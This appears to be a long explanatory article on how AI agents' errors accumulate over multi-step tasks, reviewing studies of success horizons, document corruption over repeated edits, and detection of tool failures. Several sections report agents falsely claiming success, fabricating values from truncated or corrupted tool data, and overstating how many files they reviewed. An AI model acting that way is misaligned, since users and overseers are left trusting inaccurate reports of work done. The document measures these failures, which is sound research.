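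In a second set of runs, each later message began with a reminder of the true count. All 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps. The reminder works like homing because it supplies a known position from outside. Since Serval repeated it before every message, the result doesn't show whether a single reminder would have been enough.

The model added one to the last number it had written, although every record was still in its context and it could in principle have recounted them. A motor controller never has that information. A larger model that reasons before it answers might have recounted the records.

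### The half-life hypothesis

The largest body of evidence on how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and ran agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs for the task. METR therefore measures task length in minutes of human work rather than steps.

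Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a single number could describe each curve. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. Ord thought his model fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers, but he compared them by eye and called for a formal test.

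If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 80 percent horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR measured an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is close given the noise. Across models, however, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 80 percent horizon is a quarter to a sixth of the 50 percent horizon. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant rate would predict.

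People depart from the model even further. In METR's data, they completed about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than 20 percent of the 12-hour ones. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed only about 0.4 percent of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's text gives 6.25 percent because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, but under his model the rate should be squared.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve combines results from people of different ability.

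In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A re-analysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

The scale λ sets how long the agent lasts, and the shape *k* sets how its *hazard* changes during the task. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far. It is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the figure for people was about 0.37. Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failing declines as a task goes on.

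The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50 percent horizon but a large one at high reliability. For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, a constant failure rate gives a 99 percent horizon of 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 gives 3 seconds. METR's own type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, puts the 99 percent horizon 20 times higher. Anyone who wants to run an agent unattended needs to know its horizon at this level of reliability, which Ord called "deeply uncertain".

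### A falling curve without falling risk

A failure rate that falls over many runs is weaker evidence than it seems that risk falls within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a success probability of *p* = 0.999 per step, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.98. The risk is constant within every task. After 100 steps, 90 percent of the runs on easy tasks and 13 percent of those on hard tasks have survived, or 52 percent overall. After 200 steps, 42 percent have survived overall. The first 100 steps therefore end 48 percent of the runs, while the next 100 end only 19 percent of the remainder. The overall failure rate falls only because most of the runs on hard tasks have already failed.

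Ord himself had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Some steep curves imply rising risk. But if tasks differ enough in difficulty, a curve of METR's type that falls gently enough could come from tasks with falling, constant or rising risk, and more data of the same kind would not show which.

Tasks seem to differ a great deal in how likely a model is to complete them. When a model attempts a METR task several times, the attempts usually all succeed or all fail. Zhao cites a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian that this happens in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent.

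Zhao addresses this problem by using those repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty. The curve for "both runs succeed" should then match the single-run curve at twice the length. The matching length is more than double if the risk falls during a task, and less than double if it rises.

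In METR's data, the matching length for the strongest models was typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times the original. No model showed clear evidence of a factor above two, so the repeated runs don't support the idea that risk falls within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the evidence favoured rising risk. In the second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear effect.

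Even the stronger result has two possible explanations. Errors may build up within a task, or tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent from beginning to end. Zhao's method can't distinguish between them because METR never ran the same task at several lengths. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, which no one has verified.

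### Counting errors step by step

Experiments that score each step avoid part of this problem. In Serval's ledger task, the model also had to flag any code it had seen before and add two numbers from each record. Its risk of a first error in flagging codes rose from 0.2 percent per step before step 200 to 1.1 percent after it. The addition errors showed no clear trend, and the count never failed when Serval did not interfere with it. The agent therefore had three different error curves in the same run, and one value of *p* would have described none of them well.

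Part of the rise came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, since gaps that long can't occur near the start. For codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model did no worse late in the run than early on. But it also flagged new codes as old ones more often after step 200, with 39 such errors in 3,740 new records, compared with one in 3,860 before it.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested the constant rate on a larger scale. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in four length classes, 23,392 runs in all, and concluded that success falls faster than a constant rate predicts. In the simpler of their two harnesses, average success fell from 76 percent on tasks of up to five minutes to about 51 percent on tasks of half an hour to two hours, and was 52 percent on longer tasks.

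Their argument relies on the assumption that a task in the half-hour to two-hour class has about four times as many steps as a short one. With a constant error rate per step, the predicted success rate is then the short-task rate to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B the prediction is 33 percent, and the actual rate was 22 percent. But when the same calculation is applied to all ten models, using the success rates that Khanal and colleagues publish, eight did as well as predicted or better. DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest, had a predicted rate of 74 percent and an actual rate of 85 percent. The factor of four is also low if human time is the guide, and a higher factor would make the predictions even less accurate.

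The time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs, though. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document work fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Part of the disagreement about *p* therefore comes from different choices about what to count as *n*.

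They also found that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1 percent of short tasks and 25 percent of the longest ones. They take this as a sign that early errors persist. But the result fits at least as well with long tasks being harder from the start, since a run that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors.

Assuming a constant failure rate gives a reasonable first guess of how an agent's success rate will change when a familiar kind of task gets two or three times longer. The assumption is a poor basis for estimating 99 percent reliability, and even if it fit the data well, that would not show that errors build up step by step.

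### Documents that go through many edits

METR's data record only whether a run succeeded. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from Microsoft Research, measures how damage to a document builds up. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation, and had 19 models edit them.

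The edits come in pairs, and the second edit undoes the first. For example, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so the researchers didn't need to write reference answers. They chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so they repeated some pairs.

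For each field, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the content of the final document and compares it with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score, and the tips count for 20 percent. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. The researchers also tried the simpler method of asking a language model, GPT-5.4, how similar the two documents were. On documents of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

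Each edit was a separate session. The model received the current document, an instruction and some related files that it didn't need, but not the original or any record of earlier edits. This differs from the stepper's open loop, in which the controller tracks the shaft's intended position without measuring its actual one. The model had the whole document in its current state, but after the first edit it had no way to determine what the document should have contained. If an earlier session had changed 200 g to 800 g, later sessions received a recipe that listed 800 g, with no record of the original amount.

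The table gives the average scores of six models, in percent. The last column shows what the score would be after ten round trips if every trip preserved the same share of the content as the first.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 | First round trip compounded ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
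| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0.04 |

On average, the three best models lost about a quarter of the content, and the full set of 19 lost about half. All of them did better than compounding predicts, GPT-5.4 by about 15 points. Results after the first round trip did not reliably predict later results. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 were almost level after one round trip and 16 points apart after ten.

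Several things could explain why the losses slow down. The scores average over easy and hard documents, and, as with METR's tasks, the hard ones take most of their damage early. Content that is already wrong can't be lost again. Repetition also helps. In a side experiment, GPT-5.4 finished at 87 percent when a single pair of edits was repeated ten times, compared with 67 percent when the pairs varied on the same documents.

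Later edits seem to have repaired little of the damage. In GPT-5.4's runs, the drops in score added up to 32.7 points on average, while the final score was 28.5 points below the start, so later edits must have raised the score by about 4 points. Some of that gain may have been luck, for example when a merge happened to restore the right order.

### Damage in jumps

The average scores fell smoothly, but the scores of individual documents fell unevenly. Laban and colleagues found that round trips in which a document lost 10 points or more made up 81 percent of GPT-5.4's total loss and 86 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Between these drops, a document often went through a round trip with almost no loss. This looks much more like a motor that slips occasionally than one that makes a small error at every step.

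The drops provide another test of the constant rate. In 13.9 percent of GPT-5.4's runs, the first round trip caused a drop of this size. If that risk had stayed the same, 78 percent of the runs would have had at least one such drop by the end of the 20 edits, but only 55 percent did. This again suggests that some documents are much safer than others. The better models had fewer large drops and had them later, but they were not noticeably better at avoiding small errors.

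The kind of damage also differed between models. Missing content made up around 70 percent of the loss in the weakest models but only about a quarter in the two Claude models, where the rest was content that was still there but wrong. A user may notice that a ledger has become shorter, but wrong amounts in a ledger of the right length are easy to miss.

Scores were lower on longer documents, and the gap widened during the run. In a test on five kinds of document, each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after the first round trip and 3.6 points after the tenth. Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8 percent.

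The researchers extended some runs to 100 edits. GPT-5.4 fell from 73 percent after 20 edits to 59 percent after 100, and GPT-4.1 fell from 49 to 33 percent. The losses slowed but did not stop. These runs repeated the same few pairs of edits, which makes the task easier, so 100 different edits would probably have done more damage.

### How far the result carries over

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out each edited document in full. When the researchers gave four GPT models a basic harness for reading and writing files and running code, all four did worse, by 6 points on average, even though an agent with these tools can change only the relevant lines. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 points. The agents read two to five times as much text, and they still wrote out much of the content themselves instead of using code. GPT-5.4 used code the most, in 45 percent of its edits.

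Python was the main exception, as 17 of the 19 models kept practically everything in Python files. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached 98 percent in only 11 of the 52 fields. The models did better on code and highly repetitive files than on ordinary prose, and the researchers point out that models are strongest where a program can verify their answers during training.

The method has some weaknesses. A round trip gives one score for two edits, so it's impossible to tell which one went wrong. Few users ask for an edit and then for its exact reverse. A model could also score well by changing very little, because a small change is easy to undo. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It classified 94 percent as at least partly attempted, but 17 percent as only partial attempts. The scores may therefore be slightly too high.

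After the paper was widely discussed, the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between edits, and say their simplified harness doesn't represent commercial products. They add that Python files lost less than 1 percent on average, and that real products can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. That is plausible, since even a saved copy of the original would have given the models something to compare their work with, but the clarification contains no measurements of how much these measures help.

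The published scores cover models up to March 2026 and had been rising quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished at 14.7 percent, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, finished at 71.5 percent, so current models may well do better. *WordEval* (2026), a more recent benchmark, suggests that combining edits is still difficult. It tested eight agents on editing Microsoft Word documents, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to coordinate several edits in one document than when it made them one at a time. The benchmark doesn't chain edits over many sessions, so it can't show whether the damage still accumulates as it did in DELEGATE-52.

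## Whether agents notice that a step has failed

How quickly an agent repairs its errors depends first on whether it notices them. It then has to change course, restore the work to the right state, and tell the user truthfully what happened. An agent can do some of these four things without the others. It can retry a call without recognising that anything was wrong, notice a bad value and use it anyway, or give up on a task and report that honestly. An open-loop motor controller doesn't detect its errors, so it can't respond to them in any of the other three ways.

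Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example of a false report. A user asks an agent to add a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and replies that it has added the request. But the booking's list of special requests is still empty, and the user finds out at check-in. Someone who graded the run by its final message might pass it. Microsoft's benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, compares the final records with the expected ones, so it would fail the run.

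### Wrong results without an error message

In an early test of whether models notice tool errors, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, each with a calculator result that had a changed digit, the wrong number of digits or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. Some did much worse than they had without a calculator. A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 23 to 53 percent and GPT-4's from 76 to 82 percent.

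The models did better when the researchers asked only whether to accept or reject a result. GPT-4 judged at least 91 percent of results correctly under every prompt, and the larger models rejected most of the wrong answers even on problems they couldn't solve themselves. So they could often recognise a wrong result when asked, but didn't check results while using them. Arithmetic is also relatively easy to check, because the model can estimate the answer. An agent that looks up an account balance usually has nothing to compare it with.

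Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, studied 24 multi-step tasks from an existing benchmark with simulated services, such as a file system, a travel agency and a trading platform. A layer between the agent and its tools introduced one of four faults at a chosen point in the run. Three of the faults were loud, meaning that they returned an error message. A call could time out, a tool could disappear, or a tool could reject a call as if someone had renamed one of its parameters. In the fourth, silent fault, the call succeeded but returned a corrupted value of the right type, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing one item.

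The study tested six models, in three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and a related model that doesn't. There were 1,920 trials, including some without faults. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

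To test whether agents noticed faults, Kraishan had a language model judge if an agent had treated the result of a tool call as a problem. Kraishan gave the model one call, its result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether there had been a fault. In fault-free trials, the call came from the middle of the run. Kraishan also coded a sample by hand and agreed with the model in 86 percent of cases. A finer scheme, with a separate category for agents that noticed something odd and explained it away, produced too much disagreement to use.

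| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the expected state |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials across the three loud faults and in 58.8 percent of trials with corrupted values. The second figure overstates how often agents noticed the corruption, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials in which the call had worked. If false alarms were equally common in the corrupted trials, agents noticed the corruption in only about 44 percent of the trials where they would otherwise have reported no problem. The same calculation gives 88 percent for loud faults.

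Agents noticed all the loud faults at almost the same rate, even though these faults call for quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the error message than to the content of a result. An agent can notice a corrupted value only by comparing it with something else, for example when a fuel level exceeds the size of the tank or a list is shorter than it was a moment ago.

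### Why recovery hardly changed

Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. Agents don't always do a task the same way, so even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 percent of the time. Compared with that baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

There are two reasons for this. Each fault occurred only once, so an agent could usually get past a timeout or a rejected call by trying again. And the corruption affected only the value the agent received, while the underlying data stayed correct. An agent that read the wrong balance could leave every record correct but tell the user the wrong balance, and the run would still count as recovered under Kraishan's measure.

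Among trials with the same fault, agents that noticed a problem recovered more often, but the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models. Across all faults, agents that noticed a problem recovered in 55.6 percent of trials and the others in 55.7 percent. This overall comparison is misleading because agents noticed corrupted values least often, and those values did little harm to the final state.

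Recovery drops much more when the answer depends on the bad value. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows and stopped each at a chosen result. An agent then took over with one of three versions of the history, in which the result was correct, plausible but wrong, or an explicit error. Calling the original tool again in the same way returned the correct value. The table gives the range across ten models.

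| Result in the history | Agent noticed a problem | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | – | 72–83% |
| Explicit error | 47–59% | 51–56% |
| Plausible wrong value | 21–34% | 28–40% |

These rates of noticing are lower than Kraishan's partly because Zhang and colleagues counted only agents that both identified the anomaly and acted on it. The agents had also inherited a history they hadn't produced, which may have made them less likely to question it.

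Many agents that noticed a wrong value didn't repeat the call that had produced it. Those agents completed the task 39 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for agents that repeated the call. Some agents retrieved usable data but then made a mistake when using it. One reconstructed the correct timestamps for a live broadcast, then changed its definition of the opening period and picked the wrong comment.

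Agents noticed 34 percent of wrong numbers but only 10 percent of categories that were too broad or too narrow. An interest in "blockchain" looks normal unless the agent remembers that this customer mostly watches local football. Agents noticed errors near the start of a workflow slightly more often than later ones, but they completed fewer of the tasks with early errors, probably because those errors could affect more steps.

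An agent's attempt to change course can also fail for reasons that have little to do with noticing the failed step. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 327 retail tasks with 1,665 tools, and in some runs replaced tools that the agents needed. Accuracy fell more when the replacements failed silently than when they returned errors or did a similar but different job. When only the longest alternative route remained, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 52 to 11 percent.

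Even when no tools were replaced, 72 percent of GPT-5.4's failures were runs in which the agent made some progress, made a call that didn't help, and never made progress again. Across the four models that Liu and colleagues analysed, 78 percent of the unhelpful calls in failed runs came after the agent had already found a tool that could have moved the task forward.

An agent can also complete a task when some of its values are corrupted. In experiments reported in *Outcome Monitors* (2026), corrupted values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed.

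### How agents accept bad data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) graded the agent's final answer to the user. The 30 tasks used real files and databases and a local web server. Each task had a known answer and another route to it if a tool failed. Four models completed 2,100 runs with nine kinds of fault. An answer counted as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, and as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

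| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 were correct almost equally often, but about half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek's. A user who knew only the two success rates would miss this difference.

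The type of fault mattered even more than the model. When the operating system refused access to a file, 78 percent of runs ended in an honest failure and 15 percent in a fabrication. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3 percent ended in a fabrication. In one run, the agent received only half the rows but reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars "across all rows". The true total was 48,750 dollars. The 38.3 percent figure is probably an underestimate, because the result had nothing to cut in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault.

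Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated more often when they had barely retried a failing call than when they had retried it several times. With lasting faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7 percent of runs, compared with 21 percent for those that repeated it at most once. After receiving truncated or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 percent of runs. The researchers call this *silent ingestion*, meaning that the agent accepts bad data on first contact and bases its answer on it.

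The retry counts alone are weak evidence for this explanation, since agents retry more after an error message. Retrying also wouldn't have fixed the truncated data, because the tool would have returned incomplete data again. A second experiment gives better evidence. Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the faulty call the same and varied only the *payload*, the content the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35 percent of runs when they received misleading partial data, in 20 percent when the result was empty, and in 16 percent when the tool reported that the data was unavailable. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 25 percent with partial data and zero with the explicit error message. For the smallest Llama model, it fell only from 37 to 33 percent, so a clear error message doesn't help every model.

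Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested a simpler situation, in which the agent had no way to get the answer. Each question asked for one value from a fictional company system, such as an account balance, and the tool never returned a usable one. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the result carried an error status, none of its 172 answers was dishonest, which here means that it stated a value the result didn't support or gave a false reason for withholding it. When the status was "ok", the rate depended on the content:

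| Content returned with the status "ok" | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| The value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The highest figure calls for some caution because Sethi and colleagues counted an answer as a fabrication even if the model only repeated the unusable text, for example by telling the user that the balance was "[REDACTED]". Such an answer is wrong, but few users would mistake it for a real balance.

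Truncation was the least dangerous silent fault in this study and the most dangerous in Kaynar and colleagues' tests. The models tested were different, but what the data looked like after truncation probably explains more of the difference. In the account questions, the text ended before the value, which left an obvious gap. In the revenue task, the missing rows left a shorter table that still added up to a believable total. A four-step slip in a stepper motor is hard to catch for a similar reason.

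### What prompts and a second model can change

Telling the two Claude models to check their results made no clear difference to how often they noticed failures. In 480 trials, Kraishan added a line to the prompt that asked them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The noticing rate rose by 0.6 percentage points in one model and 2.5 in the other, both within the range of chance. For corrupted values, it fell from 60.6 to 59.6 percent.

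Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent overall, mainly in cases with explicit errors. With truncated data it went from 38 to 40 percent, presumably because agents that hadn't noticed the missing data didn't apply the instruction.

Sethi and colleagues had far more success with a single added line. Before answering, the model had to write whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and the prompt listed the kinds of result that counted as a failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. A general instruction to verify the result reduced them only to 4.5–6.5 percent, depending on the wording.

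Several differences could explain why this line worked when Kraishan's didn't. It required an explicit answer about one result and gave the model an acceptable alternative to writing a value. The list of failures also closely matched the faults in the test, most of which were visible in the result, while Kraishan's agents had to spot a normal-looking wrong number in the middle of a longer task. Every result in the retrieval test was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The test therefore can't show how often the line would make an agent reject good data.

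*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents usually gave a number even after a warning about a suspect result. A prompt that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70 to 18 percent, but had no effect without the warning.

Zhang and colleagues went further than a general instruction and added a step in which the model considered whether to trust each tool result before using it. The three models they tested noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but their success rates rose much less. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but completed no more tasks than before.

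Kaynar and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supervise the agent. Once an error had appeared, the supervisor could send the agent advice after each step. Before the agent gave its final answer, ordinary code checked whether the answer's values appeared in the tool results and recalculated simple totals. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent, and fabrications fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent.

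With truncated data, fabrications fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. In 224 of the 324 runs, the supervisor never acted because it began supervising each step only after an error. The recalculation didn't help either, because it added up the same incomplete rows as the agent and got the same total.

### Whether reasoning helps

Kaynar and colleagues repeated their main experiment without *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The share of correct answers stayed the same, but the fabrication rate rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. With truncated data, it rose from 38 to 52 percent. Yet in Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

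Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from agents that normally had it. Kraishan instead compared models with and without extra reasoning. The prompt told both models in each pair to work step by step, and the reasoning model could also think for up to 2,048 tokens before it responded.

They also measured different events. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer, while Kraishan's judge assessed what the agent wrote just after the fault. If an agent noticed the fault in its hidden reasoning and tried something else without mentioning it, the judge might have counted the fault as missed. The reasoning models did change their next action 10.4 points more often than their counterparts, which fits this explanation. Kraishan instead suggests that extra reasoning helps a model find another action more than it helps it check a value, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

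The 9.3 points are also an average over all four faults, three of which are loud, so they don't measure how well reasoning models catch silent errors. The gap was 16.6 points in the Qwen pair, and the smaller gaps in the other two pairs were less certain. Recovery was about the same with and without extra reasoning. Together, the results suggest that an agent should write out some reasoning before it uses a result, but they are no reason to expect a reasoning model to notice more faults than the other model in its pair.

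### False reports of success

Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term *false success* for a claim of completion that the actual state contradicts. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, false success made up 76 percent of failures among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished. Language models that judged the runs often mistook a confident closing message for evidence that the work was done.

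Agents can also cause silent failures themselves. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes a test in which agents had learned to use an older version of a calendar service. The new version used a "guests" field, but an agent still sent "attendees". The service accepted the call and stored the event without participants, and the agent told the user that Paul and Maya were attending. Across four changes of this kind, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 23 percent of tasks, compared with 63 percent for agents with no experience. Even when the tool's description listed the new field, the experienced agents succeeded only 49 percent of the time.

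A read-back would have exposed the empty list of participants. It would also have helped in a browser test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), where Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and finished without checking the order's status. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 declared about 65 percent of the altered tasks complete and was wrong in 55 percent of those cases.

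ThinkingBox-Bench shows how much outcomes can vary between attempts at the same task. Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 65.36 percent of its attempts. It passed all 20 attempts on only 128 tasks (25.25 percent) and failed all 20 on 45. If every task had the same 65 percent chance of success, GPT-5.4 would almost never have passed one 20 times in a row, so the tasks here also differ greatly in difficulty. On the other 334 tasks, it passed some attempts and failed others, so a single success is poor evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

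Microsoft also sorted the failed runs by their main cause, and 77.5 percent fell into a category called "tool usage", which covers runs in which a tool returned an error, a precondition wasn't met or a lookup found nothing, and the agent didn't recover. Many of these runs must have contained a visible error, which the agent may well have noticed, so the figure isn't a count of silent failures. In another 12.1 percent, a tool worked but the agent used it to make the wrong change, and in 2.5 percent the agent never attempted the necessary change. Microsoft doesn't say how many failed runs ended in a false confirmation like the one about the quiet room.

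After a visible failure, false reports seem to come mostly from pressure in the request. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a user's request and a visibly failed tool call, then examined the replies. With an ordinary prompt, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8 percent of 1,200 replies. A prompt that told them to make no unsupported claims and to disclose the failure reduced this to 9.3 percent. The rate was 0.8 percent when the models had to state the status, evidence, limitation and next action separately.

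Under the ordinary prompt, the first three models tested made false claims mainly when a request forced them to choose between fixed answers or asked them to hide the failure. They made almost none when the request was neutral or merely urgent, which agrees with Sethi and colleagues' result for explicit errors.

Agents also misreport their work when no tool has failed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files small enough to fit in their context. An agent only had to see one distinctive line of a file for it to count as read, yet in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap.

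The record of which files these agents had opened was already in their context, so they had no hidden fault to discover. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, and simpler collections didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates don't apply to everyday work.

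### Results for newer models

Many of the models in the fault experiments are old. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also date from 2025. DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4 came out in 2026, but newer models have followed them too.

Zhang and colleagues tested several later models on silent errors. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 34 percent of them, GPT-5.5 28 percent and Kimi K3 26 percent. The small Qwen3.6-35B noticed 25 percent, more than the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 21 percent. The rate of noticing silent errors therefore doesn't seem to improve quickly with general ability.

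Evidence on false reports from newer models is mixed. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, 59 percent of Claude Opus 5's incomplete runs had a misleading report, compared with 75 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 95 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. *AgentDecept* (2026), which put agents under pressure and had another model judge their reports, found few deceptive reports from GPT-6 Astra and none from Claude Opus 5 in the runs with a clear verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate. The two results for Opus 5 are compatible because Smyth and colleagues counted any claim or omission that misrepresented how much the agent had read, whatever the reason. They also used long reviews, in which it is easy to leave out a file.

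## When more feedback adds errors

Agents miss many failed steps, but checking more often helps only if an agent responds to what it sees in a way that reduces the error. If its response increases the error, more checking does more harm. In the DELEGATE-52 tests, for instance, four GPT models damaged documents more when they had tools for reading files and running code.

### Good and bad responses to a measurement

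Let *x*(*k*) be the error after step *k*, here the gap between the actual state and the intended one. In the simplest model,

x(k+1) = a × x(k) + noise

The noise is the new error each step adds, and *a* is the factor that multiplies the old error at each step. If *a* is between −1 and 1, old errors fade. If it is exactly 1, they persist, like a slip in a stepper motor. If its size is greater than 1, they grow.

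Without feedback, each step multiplies the error by *a₀*. If a controller measures the error at each step and subtracts *g* times the measurement, the multiplier becomes *a* = *a₀* − *g*. The table gives the typical error after 20 steps if the error starts at zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| An error left alone | Response to each unit of measured error | a | Typical error after 20 steps |
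|---|---|---|---|
| Persists (a₀ = 1) | None | 1 | 4.5 |
| Persists | Remove half a unit | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Persists | Remove 2.2 units, which overshoots | −1.2 | 58 |
| Shrinks by a fifth (a₀ = 0.8) | None | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Shrinks by a fifth | Push 0.4 units the wrong way | 1.2 | 58 |
| Grows by a fifth (a₀ = 1.2) | None | 1.2 | 58 |
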